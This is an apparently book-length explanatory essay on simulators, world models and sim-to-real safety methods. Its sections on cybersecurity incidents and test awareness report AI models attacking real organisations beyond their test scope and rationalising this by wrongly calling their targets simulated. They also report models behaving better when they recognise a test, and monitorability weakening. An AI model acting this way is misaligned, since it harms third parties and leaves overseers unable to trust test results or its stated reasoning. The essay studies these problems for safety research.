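Could a developer build a general agent that doesn't know about the world? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent can't be good at a wide range of multi-step goals without having learned how its environment works. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence. On each, its chance of success is at least 1−δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate the probability p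 that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

The method is to offer the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two incompatible ways and see which one it tries. A competent agent picks the way that is more likely to succeed, so a series of such choices narrows down the probability. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.011 when n is 5,001. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, the average error was low even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

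An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception. Richens and colleagues show that it may be impossible to infer anything about the probabilities from its choices, so it needs no world model. Such an agent is much more short-sighted than BoMAI, which plans over a whole episode. The original proof covers only agents that see the full state of their environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

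The theorem applies only to the environment in which the agent is competent. A board-game agent that can reach any position must have learned the game, but it need not know anything about the building it runs in. If an agent can carry out long tasks on real computers for real people, it must have learned how computers and people behave, to the extent that they affect its tasks. Developers therefore can't expect to make a broadly useful office assistant safe by keeping it from learning about the people and computers it works with.

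The method could help a reviewer find out what an agent knows, but it can't show that an agent is ignorant. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may know a good deal about its environment and still plan badly, in which case its choices would understate its knowledge. Their theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

One proposal would limit an AI's knowledge further than Hubinger's STEM AI does. Developers would train the AI only on data that would be just as likely in an alternative universe where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon had built the AI and atoms followed Niels Bohr's outdated model. A critic answered that this rule would exclude almost all engineering. To design a faster processor, an AI needs to know how present-day factories work and which tools they can buy, and to discuss the trade-offs with people in English. Only a few narrow optimisation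 problems would look the same in both universes.

### Mistaking real people for simulated ones

Language-model agents have already acted outside the workspace their testers intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

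In another test, the internet connection was deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

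*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI test in simulation to find out why this had happened. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This casts doubt on whether it attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, since it may have been justifying something it would have done anyway. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

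Armstrong wanted an agent that cares about nothing outside its model. These agents acted outside the simulation and often classed what they found there as part of it. Indifference to the real world is safe only if the agent's actions can't reach it. A reviewer should therefore check the network connection itself rather than rely on the description in the instructions.

### Does good behaviour in a simulation carry over?

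If nobody can tell from an agent's design whether it will behave well, they can instead watch how it behaves in a simulated world. Jacob Cannell made an early case for this in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*. He proposed raising a community of AIs in a virtual universe where they would believe they were human and have no reason to suspect otherwise. Operators could pause and rewind the universe and listen to the AIs' thoughts. Once the universe was built, information would only flow out of it. Eventually the operators could promote the most ethical AIs to the real world.

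Some readers doubted that people could fool minds smarter than their own. One compared the plan to ten-year-olds trying to deceive a brilliant adult manipulator. Cannell replied that a prisoner who doesn't know there is a prison poses a different problem from one who does, and asked how his critics knew they weren't in a simulation themselves. One critic answered that they could at least be confident they weren't in a simulation written by someone dumber than they were.

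Cannell later considered the cost of this idea. If developers need N training runs to perfect an AI design, they could do all N in historical or fantasy worlds that contain no modern knowledge, then train the finished design once without that restriction. This would add one run, which he estimated at under $10 million for a system the size of a human brain with 30 years of experience.

A critic objected that the data would be the main expense. Developers couldn't train the AI on the internet, where it would learn about machine learning and simulations, so they might have to simulate a whole society to produce a substitute. Cannell thought a world not much more complex than Minecraft would be enough to start with, because the AI would learn from its own experience, as game-playing agents do. The critic also asked how a simulated world could test an AI that makes itself more intelligent. If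 the AI brewed a potion in the simulation to double its intelligence, the designers would have to supply a better AI, but if they knew how to build one, they would already have used it.

Cannell told the critic to forget about language models altogether in order to follow the argument. That condition matters a great deal today because the most capable agents learn from human text, so they have learned what an AI test is before anyone tests them.

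Other researchers have hoped to make an AI behave in the real world by leading it to suspect that it is still being tested. They would train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one and repeat the process before releasing it into the real world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this plan in *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*. They argue that the real world is the first place large enough to explain where the AI came from, and that it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. If a superintelligence traded on the stock market, a billion human trades might follow within a day, and its operators could not plausibly fake such a response.

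They add that real physics is simple enough to look like a complete world, unlike the rules of a computer game. This is the bit-counting argument again, since Minecraft's program may well take more bits to write down than the laws of physics. An AI inside the game would therefore have much more reason than one in our universe to suspect a larger world around it. Designers could try to falsify everything the AI checks, but they would have to understand its mind extremely well to succeed.

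Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, but the AISI incident shows that a present-day model can mistake real people for simulated ones. Mythos 5 used the supposed simulation to justify an attack, which is evidence against the hope that an AI will be careful if it doubts whether its world is real. The task may have encouraged this reasoning, since the testers had asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. An AI that expected punishment for misbehaving in a simulation might act differently.

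### Test awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same outside tests would still give trustworthy results.

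Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal workings as well as in what it writes. An investigator examines those workings during each test conversation, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of the test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of test conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

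One small experiment suggests that telling an agent it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

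*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially, with correct and false descriptions having opposite effects. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line told Fable what the benchmark measured.

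Reading a model's thoughts, as Cannell's operators would, could show whether it was behaving well only for the test. The nearest practical method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from AISI, used pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The invalid justifications from Mythos 5 add to the difficulty, since a monitor that accepts them will misjudge what the model is doing.

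Bad behaviour in a simulation is still informative. Armstrong thought good behaviour in a virtual world was no reason to release an AI, but suggested using such worlds to discover how AIs go wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks everything is simulated. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use checks good behaviour more directly, but developers can make it only after people have started using the agent.

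## How an optimiser exploits errors in its simulator

Model exploitation occurs when an agent stays entirely within its model but learns something that fails in reality, because what it learned depends on a mistake in the model. Ordinary training is enough to cause this, even if the agent isn't clever and doesn't know that it is in a simulation.

A policy's simulated score is its real score plus an error. If engineers check a simulator with randomly chosen policies, errors in both directions tend to cancel, and the simulator can look accurate on average. Training, however, keeps whatever raises the simulated score, and an error in a policy's favour raises it just as well as a real improvement does. Errors in the other direction make the agent drop policies that would have worked, and nobody sees the loss. Picking the best of many finished designs by simulated score has a similar effect, even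 without training.

An agent can greatly increase the effect of a tiny simulator error by repeating the action that triggers it. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions and the simulator wrongly gives one of them an extra point. An agent acting at random gains an average of a thousandth of a point per step from the error, which few tests would detect. A trained agent takes that action at every step and gains a full point each time.

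### Free energy and impossible atoms

Researchers met this problem long before neural world models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who used evolutionary algorithms. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. His simulator calculated their movement with Euler's method, a simple approximation that worked well for typical motion but built up errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures bred to swim evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Others, bred to jump, knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a way that triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air.

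A later simulator for soft robots saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision and pushed them out. The push added energy that had no physical source, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. The robot's design determined how accurately the program simulated it, so evolution could enlarge the error as well as use it. The researchers stopped this by raising the minimum size, damping contact with the ground and changing how the program chose its time steps.

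William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find something like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists had a well-vetted model of the forces between the atoms, but the search placed every atom at the same point in space. After they patched the model, the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

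Sims's approximation and the physicists' model were good enough for the cases people had in mind, but the searches found others that nobody had considered. Each exploit exposes a bug that someone can fix, but fixing it doesn't show how many remain. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, retells an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. At first the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, the hiders later learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to stand on boxes and ride them to the hiders' shelter, because the program let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground.

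Tricks like these fail on a physical robot, because real water gives no free energy to a twitching limb. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an older Interconnects essay by a reinforcement-learning researcher, points out that software agents lack this protection. An agent that handles email or bank accounts may train in the same kind of system it later uses, so an exploit based on a flaw in that system will also work in real use.

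### Monsters that never fired

Ha and Schmidhuber found and measured the same problem in a learned simulator in 2018. In their task, from the video game Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber began by recording 10,000 games played at random. One neural network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the 64 numbers for the next picture and whether the player would die. Together the networks formed a playable imitation of the game, and Ha and Schmidhuber used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller inside it. The controller first played the real game when they tested it.

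In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters in the imitation from firing at all during some games. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why such tricks were easy to find. The controller received the predicting network's internal memory, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory. The networks had also learned only from random play, so unusual movements could lead to situations where their predictions were wrong.

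A setting called the temperature controls how random the imitation's predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then ran each controller 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
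| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost perfectly in the model but no better than chance in the real game, where random moves score 210. With so little randomness in its predictions, the network never predicted the less common event of a monster firing, whatever the player did. The controller therefore had nothing to dodge and needed no trick to score well.

Higher temperatures made the simulated game harder and its errors more difficult to exploit reliably. At 1.15 the controller scored higher in the real game than in the simulated one, although its real scores varied widely (±556). At 1.30 the simulated game was so hard that the controller learned less from it, but its real scores varied less (±139).

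Someone who saw only the simulated scores would have picked the controller trained with noise set to 0.10, which was the worst of the five in the real game. Adding more noise helps, but Ha and Schmidhuber had to play the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting. A surgical team couldn't tune a simulator this way, because it would have to try the controllers on patients.

### When a model reverses a ranking

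If a simulator overstated every policy's return by the same amount, it would do no harm, because training would still prefer the best policy. An error causes trouble when it changes the order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this into a definition. Take two models of what follows each action, such as a simulator and reality, and use the same rewards in both. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the first and J′(π) its expected return in the second. The models are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

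J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π).

In *SimRetract*, the simulator ranked the surgical retraction policy that did worst on the real arm above several policies that did better there.

The paper's main theorem shows that reversals like this are almost unavoidable. Suppose that each model ranks some policies above others, and that the agent can choose from a range of policies that includes at least one policy together with all its slight variations. Then either the two models rank every policy in the range identically or they are exploitable.

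The proof treats a policy as a list of probabilities, such as a 30% chance of pulling left in a certain state. The return varies smoothly with these probabilities, so at each policy, each model has a direction of change in which the return rises fastest. If the two models' directions differ at some policy, there is a change that raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other. Making a small change in that direction, and another in the opposite direction, gives two policies that the models rank in opposite order. This can be avoided only if the models' directions agree at every policy, and the paper proves that the models then rank all policies the same way.

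Reversals also occur among near-optimal policies, not only among the bad ones that training discards. Slight variations of a near-optimal policy are also near-optimal, so the near-optimal policies contain a region where the same argument applies. The policies that take the same action almost every time contain such a region too. More training in the simulator therefore doesn't solve the problem.

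The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the difference will matter. It also doesn't cover every set of policies. In one of the paper's examples, the policies differ only in the probability of choosing one action over another, and a model that mixes the true probabilities with 30% pure chance still ranks all of them correctly.

### The right reward in the wrong world

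Reward hacking is the same kind of reversal with a different cause. The agent is in one world, but the reward function the designers wrote differs from the one they meant. If Armstrong's AI kills the simulated patient through a loophole in the definition of "alive", it has hacked the reward. If it cures him with a drug that looks safe only because the model leaves out liver damage, the definition may be perfect but the model is wrong, so rewriting the goal won't help.

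An exploited model can also be harder to spot. Anyone watching the first simulation will see that the patient has died, but the patient in the second looks healthy, and only someone who knows about livers will suspect a problem. Viewers could tell that Sims's swimmers moved unrealistically because most people have some idea of how things move in water. Far fewer could tell that the plasma in a simulated fusion reactor was behaving impossibly.

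Whether a behaviour is classed as exploiting the environment or as reward hacking can depend on how people fix it. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that were meant to learn to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area where they had control, which handed their units to the game's own, fairly competent AI. Dharna and colleagues class this as exploiting the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary. If the researchers had penalised the agents for crossing the boundary instead, it would have counted as reward hacking.

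*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how to construct, for any pair of exploitable models, a second reward function that produces the same reversal within one of those models. Every case of exploitation therefore corresponds to a case of reward hacking, but the converse isn't true. Suppose one policy always presses the left button, another always presses the right, and rewards depend only on the button. A badly written reward can favour the wrong button, but a mistake about what happens after each press can't, because it doesn't affect either policy's return.

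This asymmetry arises because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards but depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way, since an error at one step affects where the agent is at every later step. Results about reward hacking therefore don't automatically carry over to errors in the model. With a finite list of policies, apart from some special cases, there is always an imperfect reward function that never reverses the true ranking. The paper shows that the same conditions don't guarantee that such a model exists, and leaves open what conditions would. So an engineer comparing a handful of finished controllers can't rule out a reversal just because the list is short.

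### How far ahead an imperfect model can be trusted

If reversals are nearly always present, their maximum size matters. The simulation lemma limits it, but the lemma's usual form is far too pessimistic over long horizons.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* corrects this by tracking how much the model's forecast overlaps with the true one. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state, for any state and action. This is half the ε_T of the usual formula, which counts misplaced probability both where it is missing and where it turns up. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1−δ)^t. With δ = 1%, that is at least 90% after 10 steps and about 37% after 100. The overlap can't fall below zero, so the error levels off.

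Write h for the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). If the model's rewards are correct and lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible error in a policy's return is

B = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ).

For the tissue-pulling agent's horizon of 200 steps and δ = 0.5%, the old formula gave a limit of 199 and this one gives just under 100, which is still about half the highest possible return. No formula can give a lower limit on the same assumptions, because two models can differ by exactly this much. This happens when the agent collects the full reward forever in one model, but in the other has a chance δ at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave.

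An agent that trains in the model may choose a policy that falls short of the best one by as much as 2B in reality, because the model may undervalue the best policy by up to B and overvalue the chosen one by up to B.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the improved lemma to calculate a safe horizon. It ignores small reversals and calls two models ε-exploitable only if one prefers π to π′ by more than ε while the other prefers π′ to π by more than ε. For that to happen, the errors on the two policies would have to total more than 2ε, so at least one would be larger than ε. If B is no larger than ε, this is impossible. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives

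H = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

Up to an effective horizon of H steps, no pair of policies can have a reversal larger than ε.

With ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 1% per step then allows 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% allows 101, so making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about tenfold. A horizon of 50 steps needs an error of about 0.04%, and the tissue-pulling agent's 200 steps would need about 0.0025%.

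These figures are strict partly because ε stays at 1 while the possible return grows. One point is 9% of the highest possible return at a horizon of 11 steps, but only 1% at 101. A designer could instead accept reversals of up to 10% of the highest return at any horizon by setting B = 0.1h, which gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ). An error of 1% then allows only 12 steps, while an error of 0.01% allows about 1,100. A horizon of 200 steps requires an error of no more than about 0.056%. The choice of tolerance therefore makes little difference unless the model is accurate.

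The guarantee rules out only cases where one of two policies is much better in the model and the other is much better in reality. The worse policy might still score slightly higher in the model, and training would then choose it. The real loss in that case could exceed ε and is limited only by 2B, which equals 2ε at the safe horizon.

Engineers would struggle to apply the formula to a real simulator. It covers only MDPs with finitely many states and actions, and δ depends only on the worst case. If a world model were perfect except in one situation, where it predicted something impossible, its δ would be 1. With ε = 1, its safe horizon would then be two steps, even if no sensible policy ever reached that situation. The measure also ignores how far off a prediction is. If the model is certain that a gripper will land in one square of a grid and it lands in the next, the prediction counts as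 completely wrong, just as if the gripper had landed across the room.

Actual reversals can be far smaller than the limit. The paper tests this on tiny worlds with three states and an effective horizon of 10. In one pair of models, with δ = 0.81, the formula allows reversals of up to 8.79, but the largest was 0.66. In another, with δ = 0.64, the limit was 8.52 and the largest reversal was 4.35, which is serious when the highest possible return is 10. But these models were extremely inaccurate, and a computer search had selected them because they were exploitable.

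### Small errors in a planner, and ten points for dancing

Some agents that plan in learned models show little sign of exploitation. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) present a planner that uses a trained policy to propose five short action sequences. It adjusts each sequence to raise the return that a world model predicts, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. They tested one version, which looks 15 steps ahead, on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum with chaotic motion. Over ten test episodes for each of three training runs, the differences between predicted and actual returns were quite small.

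Spieler and Behnke conclude that the policy may not be exploiting its model. They think this is probably because the planner looks only a short way ahead, and that replanning at every step may also help to correct the model's errors. Both explanations fit the theory, since a short horizon gives errors less time to build up and each new observation replaces part of the forecast. The planner also starts from the trained policy's suggestions and changes them only a little, so it is less likely to reach situations outside the model's training data.

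The "actual" returns came from a standard physics simulator, so the test compared a learned model with the program it had learned from, not with a physical pendulum. A small error on the chosen plans also doesn't show that the model ranked them correctly against the plans it rejected. The harder task of making a simulated dog run gave less encouraging results. There the planner adds a learned estimate of all the reward beyond its short look-ahead. In TD-MPC2, an existing system whose world model Spieler and Behnke also used, this estimate was too high early in training and too low by the end. A short look-ahead therefore doesn't remove long-range errors if the planner still relies on a long-range estimate to judge its plans.

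Language models can also serve as simulators, and their mistakes can be stranger. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) wanted a language model to retain what it had learned from earlier attempts at a task. A "teacher" copy of the model read the records of those attempts and made decisions, and a "student" copy learned to make the same decisions without the records. In some versions, the teacher continued the task in a simulated world, where the same language model generated the environment's responses.

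In one simulated run of the text adventure *Detective*, the teacher was in a closet and tried dancing to see whether a silly action would have any effect. The simulator returned a message that the teacher couldn't dance there and that its score had gone up by ten points. The teacher concluded that amusing actions earn points and tried singing next. A single false reward changed its next choice, without thousands of rounds of training to find the error, and any student trained on the run would learn to copy that choice.

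In another run, the simulated description of the closet ended with a command to pick up a pistol, although choosing actions was the teacher's job. The command then became part of the record the teacher would use to make later decisions. Gou and colleagues present the two runs as illustrations and say these examples don't show how often such errors happen.

Their scores suggest that longer simulated runs can make training less effective. On *Detective*, where the maximum is 100, the model scored 31.3 before training. Students scored 42.7 when the teacher played out simulated games of up to 100 decisions, and 71.8 when it made only two decisions with one simulated reply in between. They scored 82.9 when the teacher made a single decision from a real recorded position, with no simulated replies. False rewards may not explain the whole difference, since simulated replies can be wrong in many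 other ways. Across five games, single decisions averaged 49.8 and the two-decision version 40.1, but the order reversed on *Acorncourt*, where the two-decision version scored 53.6 and single decisions scored 34.9.

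## Training so that simulator errors do less harm

A builder who can't remove every error from a simulator can still train the policy so that the remaining errors do less damage. Each method relies on an assumption about how reality might differ from the simulator, and most make the policy more cautious.

### Fitting the simulator to measurements

Engineers can correct some simulator errors before training starts by measuring how the real machine behaves. In system identification, they send the same commands to the real machine and the simulator, compare the movements, and adjust the simulator's masses, friction and motor strengths until the movements match as closely as possible. This takes time on the real machine, and it works only if the simulator's equations can describe what the machine does.

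In one test, *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated racing car with a "bicycle model", which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel, then tested it in a more realistic simulator that included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. The bicycle model cannot reproduce those forces, whatever parameter values it is given. An engineer who fitted it to a real car might match the measured laps and still get the car's behaviour wrong at higher speeds, and training may push the policy towards those speeds.

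Builders can also reduce the effect of simulator errors through the type of command they have the policy output. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, had their robot's policy output target positions for the joints. A feedback controller moved the joints towards those targets and could compensate for small errors in the simulated friction and damping.

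### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, the builder trains one policy across many versions of the simulator, drawing their physical settings at random from chosen ranges. Yu and colleagues varied the size, mass, friction and starting position of objects, and sometimes pushed or moved an object during an attempt. The method is popular because it needs few changes to a training program that already runs thousands of simulations at once. The builder has to hope that the real settings lie within or near the chosen ranges.

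Training usually maximises the average return over all versions of the simulator, and the cost limit also applies to the average. Suppose the limit is 6, and a policy has a cost of 2 in nine versions out of ten and 30 in the tenth. The policy passes because its average cost is 4.8, but if reality resembles the tenth version, the real cost will be about five times the limit.

A single policy trained for every version of the simulator may also have to compromise. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) consider two worlds that require different actions in the same state, such as an icy road and a dry one. They prove that a policy that can't tell the worlds apart must, in at least one of them, lose at least half the reward it would lose by taking the wrong action, however much data it is trained on.

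Randomisation can fail even when every simulator is nearly right. In an example from As and colleagues, the agent makes a single choice, here between a fast action and a careful one. Either can lead to a busy state, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to an idle state, which gives neither. With γ = 0.9, the busy state has a total discounted cost of 9. Suppose the probabilities and the resulting expected costs are as follows.

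| Action | Chance of the busy state in every simulator | Simulated cost | Chance in reality | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 5.4 | 70% | 6.3 |
| Careful | 50% | 4.5 | 60% | 5.4 |

If the limit is 5.4, training picks the fast action, which earns more and just meets the limit in simulation. In reality, the fast action breaks the limit, and only the careful action is safe. Adding more simulators of the same kind would change nothing, because they all share the error.

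Wider ranges don't always help either. In the racing-car test, As and colleagues widened the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still violated its safety constraint in the more realistic simulator.

### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP replaces the average with the worst case. The builder specifies an uncertainty set U, which should contain every way the world might turn out to behave, and training looks for the policy π that does best in whichever version p is worst for it:

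max over π of (min over p in U of J_p(π)),

where J_p(π) is the expected return in version p. If there is a cost limit, the policy has to meet it in every version. A policy that does so is also safe in reality, as long as reality is in the set.

In the example with the fast and careful actions, suppose the builder allows for an error of 10 percentage points in either direction. The fast action's worst-case cost is then 6.3 and the careful action's is 5.4, so training correctly picks the careful one. If the builder allows for 20 points, the careful action's worst-case cost rises to 6.3 and no policy meets the limit.

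Robust MDPs with cost limits are hard to solve, partly because the worst version of the world for reward may differ from the worst for cost. In the example, the world that leads to the busy state most often has the highest cost but also the highest reward, so training has to guard against two different worlds at once. According to As and colleagues, methods for solving them also typically require large changes to existing training programs, which has kept many practitioners from using them. Han and Feng object that preparing for the worst can make a policy too conservative to do its task well.

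### SPiDR: a cost for disagreement

SPiDR keeps the randomised simulators but raises the penalty for any step whose outcome they can't predict reliably. It measures the gap between a simulator and reality by the Wasserstein distance. If probability were sand, this would be the smallest average distance the sand had to move to turn the predicted distribution of next states into the real one. A prediction that is off by a millimetre therefore counts as a small error, whereas the measure used for the safe horizon would count it as completely wrong.

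As and colleagues prove that a policy's real expected cost is at most

average simulated cost + γLD/(1−γ).

D is the average distance between the simulated and real next states in the situations the policy reaches in simulation, with later situations counting less. L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. The second term is 0.9 for both the fast and careful actions, exactly the amount by which the simulators understate the cost. Adding it gives 6.3 for the fast action, which fails, and 5.4 for the careful one, which passes.

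Nobody knows D or L before trying the policy in reality, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. Training works like this:

1. The program draws many sets of physical settings and runs the policy in a simulator with each set, as in ordinary domain randomisation.
2. At every step, it gives the current state and action to n further simulators with different settings, and each computes a next state.
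3. It calculates the variance of each state variable across the n results and adds the variances together. The sum is the disagreement, v.
4. It records the cost of the step as c + λv instead of c, where the weight λ sets how cautious the policy should be. Any standard method for constrained MDPs can then train the policy on these costs.

For example, suppose a task has a single choice, a limit of 6 and λ = 1. Action A has a cost of 4 and a disagreement of 3, so its adjusted cost is 7 and a policy that always takes it fails. Action B has a cost of 5 and a disagreement of 0.5, so its adjusted cost is 5.5 and a policy that always takes it passes. Without the adjustment, A would have looked safer than B.

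The result depends on the weight λ. A would pass at any λ up to 2/3, and both A and B would fail at any λ above 2. The limit applies to expected cost, so at λ = 1 a policy could choose A a third of the time and B otherwise and still meet it, with an average of exactly 6. A builder who wants to rule out A altogether needs a separate ban.

As and colleagues first prove that if the added cost is at least as large as the true gap requires, a policy that meets the limit in simulation also meets it in reality. They then show that disagreement can be used in place of that gap if reality is close to the average of the randomised simulators and none of the simulators is far from that average. Even then, their bound includes a term for mismatch that disagreement doesn't detect, and λ has to be large enough to cover it. If all the simulators predicted exactly the same wrong next state, v would be zero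 and no value of λ would help. The proof excludes this case by assuming some minimum spread in the predictions.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real robots, a remote-controlled racing car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. They trained the policies entirely in simulation, then ran each one five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. For the Go1, they counted the steps in which any joint came too near the end of its range, where the legs can collide. SPiDR kept both robots within their safety limits. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on the real robots.

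Caution did little to reduce performance in these tasks. The Go1 followed commands about as well as it did with ordinary randomisation, and the car did better because it drove more slowly and stopped overshooting its target. RAMU, a robust training method, completed only 12% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials. RAMU was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had trained in one version of the simulator, without randomisation.

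A simpler idea is to train with a stricter limit and leave the costs unchanged. When As and colleagues tried this on the real car, even a limit of zero didn't make it safe, because training failed to find a policy that met the limit in simulation. A stricter limit also treats every situation alike, while SPiDR adds the most cost where the simulators differ most. In a simulated pole swing-up task, the simulators differed most near the upright position, where a small error decides which way the pole falls.

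Eight extra simulations per step were enough to stay within the limits in the three simulated tasks that As and colleagues checked, and running up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

### Staying within the robot's real repertoire

SPiDR can only penalise errors that show up as differences between simulators. If a real barrier is missing from every simulator, they will all show a clear path. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a policy learned from real demonstrations and using the simulator to choose only among actions that this policy could already produce.

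A world of five states illustrates the problem. In simulation, the shortest path to the goal passes through a state that the agent can't get out of in reality. The agent learns this path because it reaches the reward sooner, then gets stuck in the real world and fails completely. A policy learned from real experience takes a longer path that works. More training in the simulation doesn't help, because the best plan there can't be carried out in reality.

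A common remedy is to penalise the new policy for differing from the demonstrated one (the base policy). Yu and colleagues argue that this also preserves the demonstrator's faults. If the base policy takes a slow route nine times out of ten and a fast one the tenth time, a policy that always takes the fast route differs greatly from it, even though the base policy sometimes takes that route too. Their method instead requires only that the new policy choose actions the base policy has some chance of taking, a set called the base policy's support.

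Their base policy is a neural network that turns an observation and some random numbers into an action. In what they call steering, they freeze this network and train a small second one to choose the numbers, so every action still comes from the base network. Their main method, SCORE, also adds a small correction to each action for precision, so its actions can fall slightly outside the support.

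They tested it on eight tasks with a robotic arm and a many-fingered hand, including screwing in a light bulb and picking up a credit card. An operator had provided 90 to 170 demonstrations of each task. The table shows average success over the eight tasks.

| Method | What keeps it near the base policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | – | 1.8% | 37.8% |
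| FPO | Nothing | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RialTo | A penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Residual RL | Only small corrections allowed | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Steering alone | The support | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE | The support, plus small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

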